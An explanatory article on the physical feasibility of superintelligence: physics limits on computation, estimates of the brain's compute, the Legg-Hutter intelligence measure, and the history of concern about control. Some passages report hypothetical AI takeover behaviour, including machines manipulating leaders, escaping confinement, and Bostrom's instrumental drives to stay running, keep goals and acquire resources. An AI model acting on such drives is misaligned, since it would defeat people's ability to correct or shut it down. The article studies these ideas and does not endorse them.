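# Physical feasibility of superintelligent machines and whether they could be kept under human control

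## What has been claimed about superintelligent machines?

A superintelligent machine, or superintelligence, is a computer system that far outperforms humans, including large groups of experts, in almost every domain. Nobody has built one. Since at least 1951, scientists have argued about whether anybody could, how soon, and whether people could control it.

On 1 May 2014, the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell summarised the case for worrying about superintelligent machines in an opinion article in The Independent, a British newspaper (Hawking, Russell and colleagues, 2014). The article's headline began *Stephen Hawking: 'Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence'*, referring to a Hollywood film then in cinemas. The four scientists thought it would be a serious mistake to dismiss intelligent machines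 as science fiction.

### The argument of 2014

Their reasoning runs roughly as follows.

1. No physical law stops anyone from arranging matter so that it computes better than the matter in a human brain does.
2. Machines with superhuman intelligence could repeatedly improve their own design, so the change might be explosive.
3. Such machines might outsmart financial markets, out-invent researchers, manipulate leaders and develop weapons that people cannot understand. In the short term the effect of artificial intelligence (AI) depends on who controls it. In the long term it depends on whether anyone can control it at all.
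4. Outside a few non-profit institutes, hardly anyone does serious research on this.
5. So people should ask now what they can do to improve the chances of a good outcome.

Hawking and colleagues also thought that AI might help to end war, disease and poverty, and they called its arrival potentially the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity. Three of the four sat on the advisory board of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, one of the institutes they praised in the article (University of Cambridge, 2014).

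Two of the steps need more support than the article gives them. The first step is about computation and the next is about machines with superhuman intelligence, but the article gives no argument that enough computation produces such intelligence. A pocket calculator, for example, is better than any person at long division but does not have superhuman intelligence.

The authors also give no date for superhuman machines. They convey urgency by citing landmarks of the day (self-driving cars, a computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, the assistant Siri) and by asking whether humanity, if aliens sent a message that they would arrive in a few decades, would just tell them to call when they get here. Aliens who had announced their arrival would certainly be coming, and roughly on schedule, but a sceptic about AI disputes that superhuman machines are.

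### Limits, and the human brain as a limit

One sentence in the article contains two claims of very different strength. The first is that "there are no fundamental limits to what can be achieved", and the second, after a colon, is the statement about physical law and the brain. *Transcending Complacency on Superintelligent Machines* (2014), an earlier version for the Huffington Post, has the same sentence, so the pairing is not the result of a newspaper editor's cut.

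The statement about the brain neither restates nor proves the statement about limits, though the colon between them suggests that it does. "No fundamental limits" means that physics allows infinite computing ability. "No physical law precluding" something better than a brain means only that physics allows more computing ability than a human brain has, which would be true whether the maximum were one and a half times the brain's ability or a trillion times. Likewise, no law of nature stops engineers from building a vehicle that outruns a cheetah, but the speed of light still limits how fast vehicles can go.

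L is in fact finite. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a report written mostly at Google DeepMind, list the ceilings that would bind even a superintelligence:

- Information cannot travel faster than light.
- Erasing a bit of information gives off a minimum amount of heat (the Landauer limit).
- Bremermann's limit caps the speed of computation, and the Bekenstein bound caps the information that a finite space with finite energy can hold.
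- Some problems have no general solution at any speed. No program can decide, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop.
- Experiments on living organisms or whole economies take as long as they take, unless someone can simulate them accurately enough. Building things costs time and energy too.

These limits refute the claim of "no fundamental limits". They are much less useful for estimating how far a machine could surpass people, and Genewein and colleagues admit that it is hard to tell from them whether a particular feat, such as curing ageing, is possible.

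Perhaps the four scientists only meant that no limit sits at the human level. In that case their first clause means no more than their second, which is defensible but modest. It requires only that the human brain not be the best computer that physics permits, and a better arrangement of matter could exist without anyone being able to find it or pay for it. Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* goes further, claiming that "no discernible principle" would prevent an AI more intelligent than any person alive. This is a stronger claim because it is about intelligence and not just computation, though the word "discernible" weakens it somewhat, since there might be an obstacle that nobody has noticed.

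### What the words mean

Much depends on how capable a machine must be to count as superintelligent. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the word for a mind that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in nearly every field of interest. This definition doesn't specify which humans the mind must outperform, or whether it must outperform them individually or as a group.

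Genewein and colleagues set a stricter standard than Bostrom. Their superintelligence must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, which is about the workforce of an entire specialised research field. It must also be faster than they are, for example by a factor of ten. The experts may use only the technology of 2010, because with better tools and enough time they could build a superintelligence themselves and give it the problem. A machine that greatly outperformed every individual scientist, but not a whole field of them, would meet Bostrom's definition but not this one.

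Human-level AI, also called artificial general intelligence (AGI), is a system about as capable as a typical person at most cognitive tasks. DeepMind's AlphaGo plays the board game Go better than any human, but it is neither human-level AI nor a superintelligence, because both terms require ability across a broad range of tasks.

Genewein and colleagues support these rough categories with a formal measure, the Legg-Hutter score, which is an agent's weighted average performance across all computable tasks. Each task has a weight of 2^−K, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it, so simpler tasks count for more. The boundaries of "human-level" and "superintelligent" stay informal because the score rises continuously, with no natural step at the human level, and nobody can calculate it exactly.

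Current systems don't fit the categories well because their abilities are so uneven. AI agents have constructed a proof that the equations of fluid flow, with an external force, can break down in finite time, and have helped translate a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. But Genewein and colleagues list continual learning, very long inputs and robust planning among the weaknesses of today's models.

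Developers train such a model, a large neural network, to predict the next piece of text in internet-scale data (pretraining). They then refine it, often by rewarding answers that score well (post-training). The model writes its answer piece by piece, and it can use extra computation to reason first or act as an agent that uses software tools. The second International AI Safety Report, quoted in *AI Safety* (2026), attributes a growing share of recent gains to techniques applied after pretraining.

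Engineers measure hardware speed in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), where one operation is a basic arithmetic step such as an addition or a multiplication. FLOP/s do not measure how intelligent a machine running at a given speed would be.

People often confuse control with alignment. Control is people's lasting ability to correct, redirect or shut down a system. Alignment means making a system's aims match what people intend. The mathematician Norbert Wiener described both problems before either had its present name. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he warned that when a machine handles its data faster than people can follow, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". People could then have a working off switch and still fail to use it in time.

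To illustrate the alignment problem, Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. The factory does exactly what its program specifies, and its owner is bankrupted by a huge stock of unsaleable bottles. Wiener concluded that if people cannot step in while a machine is running, they had better be sure that its purpose is the one they want and "not merely a colorful imitation of it". Control and alignment can therefore partly substitute for each other, since dependable control lets people survive a badly chosen aim, and a well-chosen aim makes losing control less dangerous. The 2014 article frames the whole question as one of control.

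### Where the idea came from

Little in the article was new, and it credited some earlier writers. In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing said that a machine might come to think more intelligently than people do, and that even if people kept it subservient by cutting the power at strategic moments, they should feel humbled as a species; Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, quotes the passage. Turing expected machines to take control eventually, but according to *Mocking AI Panic* (2015) he called the prospect "remote" and dated it only to "the next millennium". Wiener added a working example, a draughts program that learned to beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of training, and so partly escaped his control without being cleverer than him at anything else. The statistician Irving John Good added the idea of machines that design better machines. Good (1959), in *Speculations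 on perceptrons and other automata*, foresaw an "explosion" and wrote that the important thing would be to give machines the aim of serving people, but Good (1965), in the better-known *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, held that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, popularised the term "singularity" for the arrival of superhuman intelligence, noting that John von Neumann had already used the word in a looser sense. Vinge said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, and argued that nobody could keep a superhuman mind safely confined. Bostrom's book came out two months after the article and was the first widely read systematic treatment of the subject. Bostrom argued that almost any final goal can go together with almost any level of intelligence,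 so a brilliant machine need not be benevolent. He also argued that most final goals give an agent reason to stay running, keep its goals and gain resources, a thesis he called instrumental convergence.

### Four separate claims

Turing and Vinge both thought that machines could outgrow human control, but they differed by centuries on when. The term "superintelligence" covers at least four propositions, and disagreements like this are easy to miss when people argue for or against them as if they were one.

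- Possible: someone could build a superintelligence. The evidence comes from physics, from what scientists know about brains, and from the theory of computation.
- Likely soon: someone probably will, within a few decades at most. Here the evidence is trends in computing power and spending, results on tests, and the track record of forecasts.
- Hard to control: if someone builds one, people will struggle to correct it, redirect it or shut it down. This is a conditional claim, and it could be true of a machine that nobody ever builds.
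- Worth preparing for: people should put effort into the problem now. This depends on the odds and the stakes, and also on whether early work would do any good.

Only one of these claims strictly implies another, since anything likely to happen soon must be possible. Otherwise, evidence about one claim does not by itself bear on the others. Calculating the energy needed to erase a bit does not show when to expect a superintelligence. A failed forecast is evidence against the claim that superintelligence is likely soon, but it has no bearing on whether the machine would accept being switched off.

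Tegmark's own writing shows that someone can accept some of these claims and not others. A year before the newspaper article, Tegmark (2013), in Edge's *What Should We Be Worried About?*, wrote that there was nowhere near a consensus on whether a singularity would come within our lifetime, or on whether to work for or against it. He still thought that even a 1% chance of one would justify spending at least 1% of GDP on studying the issue and deciding what to do. Someone who put the chance at 1% would reject "likely soon" but accept "possible", and could support the spending because so much is at stake. They could do so without a firm view on how hard the machine would be to control, since part of the money would go toward finding that out, but they would have to believe that early study helps. A critic who thinks the eventual machines will be too unlike anything researchers can examine today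 could accept both the 1% and the stakes and still oppose the spending.

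## Do the laws of physics allow computers far more powerful than the brain?

The laws of physics allow computers far more powerful than the brain, if "powerful" means the number of basic operations per second. Physics limits a computer's speed, memory and energy efficiency. The best-known calculation of these limits, in Seth Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), gives a maximum of about 5 × 10^50 operations per second for a one-kilogram computer. A reasonable estimate of the speed needed to match a human brain is around 10^15. Both figures are uncertain and they don't count quite the same thing, but they are 35 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) apart, which leaves a lot of room for error.

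This is evidence about hardware and not about intelligence, but it bears directly on the opening step of the 2014 argument.

### Energy limits speed

To flip a bit from 0 to 1, a computer has to move something physical, such as an electric charge or the spin of an atomic nucleus, into a new state that differs detectably from the old one. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution* (1998), worked out how fast any physical system can do this. They proved that the change takes at least

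t = πħ / 2E

seconds. Here E is the system's average energy in joules, counted from the lowest energy it can have, and ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 1.05 × 10^−34 joule-seconds. A system with energy E can therefore make at most 2E/(πħ) such changes per second.

A system's energy limits how fast it can change because of how quantum states evolve. Any quantum state is a sum of components with definite energies, each oscillating at a frequency proportional to its energy. The components start in step, and the system reaches a fully distinguishable new state only once they have drifted far enough out of step for the overlap with the old state to cancel to zero. Low-energy components oscillate slowly, so a system with little energy takes longer to get there. Physicists already had a similar limit based on the spread of a system's energies, but it did not rule out arbitrarily fast change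 in a system with a modest average energy and a huge spread. Margolus and Levitin ruled this out by proving a limit based on average energy.

The rate 2E/(πħ) applies to a system that flips back and forth between two states. A long computation, which runs through a long series of different states, can reach only half that rate. Adding one joule to a computer, roughly the energy needed to lift an apple one metre, can therefore add at most about 3 × 10^33 operations per second.

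Few systems come close to this limit. *Systems that saturate the Margolus-Levitin quantum speed limit* (2025) proves that a state must meet very restrictive mathematical conditions to reach it exactly. According to *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (2025), the logic gates of quantum computers can reach it if one counts only the energy that drives the gates. Conventional chips fall far short because each gate moves millions of electrons. Information processing in living things is also much slower than the limit, except in photosynthesis.

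Deriving a limit on computing speed from a limit on physical change requires assuming that each logical operation ends in a state fully distinguishable from the one it started in, as the review *Quantum speed limits* (2017) makes explicit. *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy* (Jordan, 2017) showed that this assumption can fail. Jordan designed a theoretical quantum computer that occupies many neighbouring steps of a computation at once, like a broad wave travelling along the list of steps. Because the wave is broad, it needs very little energy, and it passes through only about three fully distinguishable states, however long the list is. The number of operations the machine performs per second for each unit of energy grows without limit as the computation gets longer.

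Jordan concluded that energy alone doesn't cap computing speed. A cap also requires limits on how densely matter can store information and how fast signals can travel. This makes Lloyd's figure less certain as a strict ceiling, but because it means computers might be able to exceed that figure, it doesn't support the claim that physics rules out machines much faster than the brain.

### Entropy limits memory

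A system that can be in W distinguishable states can store log₂W bits. Its thermodynamic entropy is S = k ln W, where k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin, so its maximum memory is S/(k ln 2) bits. More energy or more room increases the number of available states, and therefore the maximum memory.

To calculate the maximum for a particular object, one has to know something about what it consists of. The physicist Jacob Bekenstein found a ceiling that holds regardless. A system with total energy E that fits inside a sphere of radius R can store at most

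I = 2πRE / (ħc ln 2)

bits, where c is the speed of light. Bekenstein's reasoning started from black holes. If an object contained more entropy than this, somebody could lower it into a black hole and the total entropy of the universe would fall, contrary to the second law of thermodynamics. For a kilogram of matter within a radius of five centimetres, the bound works out at about 10^42 bits. That is far more than matter at such a density could actually hold, and only a black hole reaches the bound exactly.

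### Erasing a bit costs energy

In the 1950s the mathematician John von Neumann guessed that every logical operation must give off a minimum amount of heat. As Lloyd recounts, the guess was wrong, and the physicist Rolf Landauer found the correct version in 1961. The minimum applies only to operations that destroy information. Each bit that a computer erases costs at least

kT ln 2

joules, where T is the temperature of the surroundings in kelvins. At 300 K, a warm room, this Landauer limit is about 2.9 × 10^−21 joules.

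The basic laws of motion never merge two different states into one, so information about the past of an isolated system doesn't disappear. When a computer resets a bit to 0, the record of whether it was 0 or 1 has to go somewhere. The computer can move that record to another bit, but this doesn't erase it. If the record goes into the random motion of molecules, the entropy of the surroundings rises by at least k ln 2, which at temperature T means at least kT ln 2 of heat.

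An operation is reversible if anyone who knows the output can work out the input. NOT is reversible because it turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. AND is not, because an output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs. In 1973 the physicist Charles Bennett showed that a computer can carry out any computation using only reversible operations. One example is the Toffoli gate, which takes three bits and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. Applying it twice restores the original three bits, so it loses no information. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two. A reversible computer keeps its intermediate results, copies out the answer and then runs backwards to return its working memory to its starting state without erasing anything.

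The Landauer limit applies to erasing information, and in principle a computer can avoid most erasure. It can't easily avoid all of it, because any real machine makes errors and has to erase the faulty bits. Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, point out that a machine with an endless supply of blank memory could record as much as it liked with almost no heat, but preparing that memory takes energy. They conclude that the limit is a fair benchmark for machines that repeatedly reuse their memory, which in practice means nearly all machines.

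### Lloyd's one-kilogram computer

Lloyd combined the limits to find the best possible computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre.

1. The total energy of a kilogram of matter is mc², or about 9 × 10^16 joules.
2. Putting this into 2E/(πħ) gives 5.4258 × 10^50 operations per second. How the computer divides the energy among its parts makes no difference to the total: with twice as many logic gates, each one runs half as fast.
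3. To estimate the memory, Lloyd treated the energy as a gas of light particles in a one-litre box. The gas would have a temperature of roughly 600 million kelvins and enough entropy for about 2 × 10^31 bits.
4. Each bit could then flip about 10^19 times per second. Light needs about a third of a nanosecond to cross the ten-centimetre box, so a bit would flip billions of times before a signal from it reached the far side.

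Because of the fourth point, the machine would be good only at work that splits into many nearly independent pieces. Compressing it would shorten the delays and make it better suited to work in which each step depends on the last. The extreme case is a black hole about 10^−27 metres in radius, which would perform the same number of operations per second on only 4 × 10^16 bits.

Lloyd warned that "there is no guarantee that these limits will ever be attained". To use all its energy for computing, the machine would have to convert all its matter into radiation. Its memory would then look like a thermonuclear explosion, which nobody knows how to control. The machine would also have to correct errors. Even if only one operation in ten billion went wrong, removing the faulty bits would take about 4 × 10^26 watts, slightly more than the Sun's output. Lloyd thought this was a good reason to run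 the machine more slowly than physics allows.

Lloyd's figure for ordinary matter is more useful. A kilogram contains around 10^25 atomic nuclei. If each one stored a bit, and the usual electromagnetic forces between nuclei and electrons could flip each bit about 10^15 times per second, the kilogram could perform 10^40 operations per second without exploding. Such a computer would still be extraordinarily hard to build. Even reading out 10^23 bits one after another at a trillion bits per second would take thousands of years. But quantum computers already stored bits on single nuclei and atoms in 2000, so that part of the design isn't speculative.

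Other physicists have proposed lower ceilings by taking gravity into account. Gambini, Porto and Pullin (2005), in *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing*, start from the idea that no clock is perfect. A more accurate clock has to be heavier, and a clock that is too heavy for its size collapses into a black hole. Quantum states that evolve by an imperfect clock gradually blur, which causes errors, and a computer can't send out information about its errors faster than light. The blurring grows with the square of the energy in each operation, so it affects a serial computer most. Gambini, Porto and Pullin calculate a maximum of 10^47 operations per second for Lloyd's computer running in parallel and 10^42 running serially.

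Ng's *Clocks, Computers, Black Holes, Spacetime Foam, and Holographic Principle* uses similar reasoning to argue that the number of bits times the square of the speed can't exceed about 10^86 per second squared for any "simple" computer, meaning one that doesn't consist of separate parts taking turns. For a one-kilogram black hole, this gives 10^35 operations per second, compared with Lloyd's 10^51. The figures differ because Lloyd considers only the time one operation takes, while Ng also requires the machine to stay accurate over its whole running time.

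| Ceiling for one kilogram | Operations per second | Factor above 10^15 |
|---|---|---|
| Lloyd, all matter converted to energy | 5 × 10^50 | 10^35 |
| Gambini and colleagues, parallel | 10^47 | 10^32 |
| Gambini and colleagues, serial | 10^42 | 10^27 |
| Lloyd, ordinary matter | 10^40 | 10^25 |
| Ng, black hole | 10^35 | 10^20 |

The gravitational bounds may well be wrong, because they depend on ideas about quantum gravity, for which physicists have no accepted theory. Such an error would hardly matter for the comparison with the brain, because the lowest figure in the table is a hundred billion billion times higher than 10^15.

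### How much computing does the brain do?

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, less than many light bulbs. It has about 10^11 neurons (nerve cells), which signal to one another with electrical pulses called spikes, across some 10^14 to 10^15 connections called synapses. Its parts are slow. The average neuron probably fires no more than about once per second, while the transistors in a computer chip can switch billions of times per second. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at around 100 metres per second, about three million times slower than light. The brain makes up for this with the number of parts that work at once.

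Any figure for the brain's computing speed is an estimate. The most thorough attempt at one is Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, wrote it for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and consulted more than 30 experts. He used four methods to estimate how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any cognitive task that a brain can perform, given the right software.

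| Method | Basis | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | Arithmetic needed to imitate the signals between neurons | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Functional | Software that does the job of the retina, scaled up | 10^12 to 10^20 |
| Functional | Software that does part of the job of the visual cortex, scaled up | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 |
| Limit | Bit erasures that 20 watts can pay for | at most about 7 × 10^21 |
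| Communication | Traffic between neurons, compared with traffic in computers | about 10^14 to 3 × 10^17 |

Carlsmith put the most weight on the mechanistic method. It assumes that processes inside a cell affect the brain's performance only by changing the signals the cell sends out, so a model can leave out most of the biology. If each synapse receives between 0.1 and 1 spikes per second, the brain's synapses receive between 10^13 and 10^15 spikes per second in total. Simple models of how a spike affects the receiving neuron take about one FLOP per spike, and Carlsmith allowed up to 100 in case the process is more complicated. That gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. A separate allowance for computing whether each neuron fires gives the same range.

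Learning probably doesn't add much to the computation needed. New synapses grow rarely compared with how often neurons spike, and several experts thought that a network that learns would need roughly twice as much computation as one that doesn't. The brain also has slower chemical signals and cells other than neurons that may take part in its work. Carlsmith guessed that these matter but don't need comparable amounts of arithmetic.

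The functional method starts from a part of the brain whose job software can already do. In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the retina, which does the first stage of visual processing, performs about 10^9 calculations per second. He assumed that it only detects edges and motion, but neuroscientists now know that it does more. Neural networks that predict the retina's actual output need roughly 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s. Scaling up to the whole brain multiplies either figure by a thousand to a million, depending on whether the scaling is based on mass, energy use, neurons or synapses. Estimates based on the visual cortex are even less certain, because they require guessing what share of the cortex is used for a task like labelling photographs. In the summary *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), Carlsmith calls the inputs "very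 made-up".

For the communication method, Carlsmith reported only other people's rough estimates. The computer scientist Paul Christiano, for example, estimated that the brain moves information no faster than a single V100, an Nvidia chip that performs about 10^14 FLOP/s.

Carlsmith judged that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough for the task, and that there is less than a 10% chance that it needs more than 10^21. The first figure is in the middle of the mechanistic range. Carlsmith found the reasons to go lower more persuasive than the reasons to go higher. Neurons are noisy and many seem to duplicate one another's work, so modelling each one may be unnecessary. Evolution also worked under constraints that engineers don't share. It had to fit the brain into a skull, build it from cells and encode it in a small genome, and it could never start over. Finally, it is generally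 easier to show that an amount is enough than to show that nothing less would do. Carlsmith compares this to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows how many bricks are enough for a bridge but not the fewest that would work.

There are good reasons not to rely too heavily on the number. Carlsmith notes that the choice of experts may have favoured those who expect low requirements. Neuroscientists also have a poor record of turning wiring diagrams into working models. They have had a map of the 302 neurons of the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* since 1986, but as of 2020 nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations. In 2017 the researchers Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulated 1970s microprocessor. They had complete access to the chip, yet the methods failed to reveal how it processes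 information. Methods that can't explain a simple chip are unlikely to have already settled how much of the brain's detail matters.

### Copying a brain takes more than matching it

Other estimates are much higher than 10^15 FLOP/s, but some of them measure something different. In 2008 Bostrom and the researcher Anders Sandberg estimated the computing power needed to emulate a brain, which means reproducing its inner workings in software so closely that the copy behaves like the original. Carlsmith reports that their estimates range from 10^15 FLOP/s for a model of whole populations of neurons to 10^43 for one that follows the random behaviour of single molecules. In an informal poll at a workshop on brain emulation, the consensus was that the necessary level of detail lies between individual spiking neurons (10^18) and the cell's chemistry (10^25).

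Hardly anyone thinks a machine would have to track every molecule in the brain to match it. If it did, the margin that physics allows would mostly disappear, because the top figure of 10^43 would exceed what a kilogram of ordinary matter could do even at Lloyd's limit. But calculators do arithmetic without tracking the molecules in a brain, and today's AI systems match people at many tasks without imitating neurons in any detail. Emulation figures matter for copying a particular person's mind, but they are closer to a worst case for a machine that only has to do what brains can do.

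### Comparing the two numbers

A single FLOP takes many of the logical operations that Lloyd counted, which are the smallest possible steps, such as flipping one bit. According to figures that Carlsmith collected, multiplying two 8-bit numbers takes a conventional digital circuit about 3,000 transistors, and multiplying two 32-bit numbers takes more than 20,000. If one FLOP takes 100,000 logical operations, a generous assumption, the ceiling for a kilogram of ordinary matter drops from 10^40 operations per second to 10^35 FLOP/s. That is still 20 orders of magnitude more than Carlsmith's 10^15.

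If Carlsmith's figure of 10^15 FLOP/s is right, computers have outpaced the brain at arithmetic for years without approaching the theoretical limits. In 2020 the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku already performed about 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s, some 400 times that figure. Nvidia's B200, an AI chip announced in 2024, performs about 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s on its own at the 16-bit precision common in AI work. A machine must also store enough data and move it to the right place in time, but the laws of physics clearly don't rule out computers far more powerful than the brain.

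Energy efficiency is where the brain still does well. At 300 K, 20 watts would pay for

20 / (2.9 × 10^−21) ≈ 7 × 10^21

bit erasures per second. If the brain does the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP/s, it spends 2 × 10^−14 joules on each, or about 7 million times the Landauer limit. The B200 draws about 1,000 watts, which comes to roughly 4 × 10^−13 joules per FLOP, or 150 million times the limit. So the brain is about 20 times as efficient as the chip on this estimate, and both are a very long way above the cost of erasing one bit.

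### Is the brain already near the limit?

Comparing a FLOP with a single erasure is a little unfair, because a conventional circuit erases many bits per multiplication. The most efficient digital design that Carlsmith cites erases about 512 bits to multiply two 8-bit numbers. By that standard, the brain's energy use is roughly 14,000 times the limit instead of 7 million times. The AI researcher Jacob Cannell took this argument further in a 2022 essay on the forum LessWrong.

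Cannell asked how energy-efficient an ordinary computer could become, setting aside reversible computers and other exotic hardware. The Landauer limit of kT ln 2 per bit is too low a standard for such a machine, because a bit that reliably withstands thermal noise takes many times that much energy. Sending a signal along a wire also uses energy in proportion to the distance, and a brain (or anything that works like one) has to send a great many signals over long distances. Taking both requirements into account, Cannell concluded that the brain is already close to the maximum energy efficiency of ordinary hardware.

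The critics who replied, mostly in 2023, focused on the energy that signals lose in wiring. A signal loses far less energy per millimetre in an optical fibre or a superconducting cable than in a thin wire or a nerve fibre, so the loss that Cannell treated as a limit depends partly on the material carrying the signal. If that is right, a better machine could do considerably more with the same energy, even without reversible logic.

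The evidence in Carlsmith's report, which predates this exchange, favours the critics, at least on the literal question of whether the brain is near a *thermodynamic* limit. A typical spike in the cortex gives off 10^10 to 10^11 kT. Since it reaches about 1,000 to 10,000 synapses, it uses around 10^6 to 10^8 kT to deliver what may be a single bit to each one. A 1998 study estimated that synapses and cells use 10^5 to 10^8 times the thermodynamic minimum energy. Evolution can do much better on a small scale, since the machinery that assembles proteins in a cell operates at only about ten times the Landauer limit.

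Cannell's narrower claim, that the brain is close to the best possible *irreversible* machine with conventional wiring at body temperature, is harder to refute because it depends on which materials and designs count as conventional. If it is true, engineers can't expect artificial brains to become thousands of times more efficient than real ones without switching to a very different kind of hardware. Reversible computing is the obvious candidate, but it is far from ready. Michael Frank, who works on it, has said that it needs devices so precise that today's best would seem as crude as chiselled stone tablets.

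Even if Cannell is entirely right and nobody ever builds a computer more efficient than the brain, a computer could still do far more computing by using more energy. A human brain has to fit through a birth canal and run on the energy a person can get from food, but a computer has neither constraint. At the brain's efficiency, one gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, would supply 50 million brains' worth of computing. At the B200's lower efficiency, it would supply about two million, ignoring cooling and other overheads. Whether anyone could obtain that much power and that many chips is a separate, practical question.

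Signals take longer to cross a larger computer, but the brain is far from the physical limit here too. A nerve signal moving at 100 metres per second takes about a millisecond to cross ten centimetres of brain, and light travels 300 kilometres in that time.

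## Does more computing power bring more intelligence?

More computing power brings more intelligence only if a program can make good use of it. Physics allows machines that perform vastly more operations than a brain, but someone still has to find such a program. Mathematicians have a theory of what the most intelligent possible program would do, but running that program would require unlimited computation. Some engineering methods do work with limited computation, though there is no full theory of why they work or how much intelligence they can produce.

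### A scale with no special place for humans

After reviewing dozens of definitions by psychologists, the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their *Universal Intelligence* (2007) turns this definition into a formula, the Legg-Hutter score. In each turn, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, and the agent responds with an action. Games, exams and jobs can all be described this way. The total reward from any one environment can't exceed 1, which keeps the scores comparable.

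The agent's intelligence is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^−K(μ) × V(π, μ)

where π is the agent, μ is an environment, and the sum runs over every environment that a computer could simulate. V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment. K(μ), as before, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it, so each extra bit halves the environment's weight.

Simpler environments count for more because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Most people asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10. The formula 2k^4 − 20k^3 + 70k^2 − 98k + 48 also fits the four numbers, but it gives 58 next. Legg and Hutter wanted their measure to reward agents that expect the simpler pattern.

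Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, gets a very low score because it can do only one fairly complicated thing. It scores lower than a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have worked well.

The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter devised. It works as follows.

1. AIXI starts by treating every computable environment as a possible description of the world, with simpler ones more probable.
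2. After each observation, it raises the probability of the environments that predicted the observation well and lowers the others.
3. It works out the expected future reward of every possible course of action, averaged over all the environments that remain.
4. It takes the best first step, and repeats.

AIXI needs no separate instruction to explore, since an action that reveals something useful also raises its expected reward later on.

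Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can calculate K in general. But programs can approximate AIXI, and Genewein and colleagues note that some approximations are guaranteed to improve with more computation. In principle, a good enough approximation would therefore outperform any agent that falls short of AIXI, including a human. Legg and Hutter didn't know how well a human would score, but they suspected that the brain is too specialised for processing information from human senses to do especially well in complex, unfamiliar environments.

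A "good enough" result might take too much computation. The crudest method is to run every program up to a certain length and see which ones fit the observations. Each extra bit of length doubles the number of programs. Lloyd's one-kilogram computer, which would resemble a thermonuclear explosion, could run every program of up to about 190 bits for only a single step each in a year. That is about 24 typed characters, too few to state the rules of chess.

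Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledged in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that the measure is hard even to use as a test. Some researchers also object to its weights. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the link between intelligence and good decisions but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The weights also depend on the programming language, because the length of the shortest program does. Changing the language might add only ten bits to an environment's description, but that would cut its weight by a factor of about a thousand. The ranking of two ordinary agents could therefore depend on an arbitrary choice of language. This doesn't undermine the case for room above the human level, because each language has its own version of AIXI at the top of the ranking.

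### What extra computing has bought

One reason to expect more computing power to help is that a lot of thinking resembles search. Making a prediction means searching for a hypothesis that fits the evidence, and planning means searching for actions that work. A faster computer can search through more hypotheses and plans in the same time.

This isn't enough in chess, where a program that tried every continuation would run out of time long before it played well. Strong engines ignore almost all continuations and estimate the value of positions instead of playing them out. Genewein and colleagues credit most breakthroughs to this kind of improvement in search efficiency. But each shortcut builds in an assumption about the problem, and if that assumption rules out the right answer, more computation won't find it.

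Large language models depend less on hand-made shortcuts because they learn their own from data. Their errors in predicting text tend to follow an approximate power law as developers increase computation, data and model size together. Each tenfold increase in computation then cuts the error by about the same percentage, which would be about 11% if the exponent were 0.05. These gains are dependable but expensive, and a given reduction in prediction error doesn't produce a fixed gain in intelligence. Models also need enough data for their size, and DeepMind's Chinchilla outperformed larger models that had been trained on too little. Giving a finished model more time to reason also helps, but according to Genewein and colleagues the benefit levels off fairly quickly.

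Some advantages of digital systems grow with computing power even if nobody finds a better algorithm. Genewein and colleagues list six.

| Advantage | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Input and output speed | A language model can take in several books in seconds |
| Processing speed | Faster chips shorten a chain of reasoning, and more chips allow more chains at once |
| Memory | Today's models have already memorised large parts of the internet |
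| Moving between machines | A system can switch to a better computer, perhaps while it is running |
| Exact copying | A copy starts out with everything the original has learned |
| Sharing experience | Identical copies can pool what they learn by averaging the changes to their networks |

People benefit from better computers too, but they can't copy a colleague or load her experience into their own heads.

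### Many copies of an ordinary mind

Exact copies of a system that isn't superintelligent could together form a superintelligence if they ran fast enough. On Carlsmith's estimate, a gigawatt of B200 chips provides about as much computing power as two million brains. Suppose those chips ran 200,000 copies of a system as capable as a good scientist, each thinking ten times as fast as a person. In one year the copies would do two million researcher-years of work. Genewein and colleagues' standard for superintelligence is the work of tens of thousands of experts over ten years, or a few hundred thousand researcher-years.

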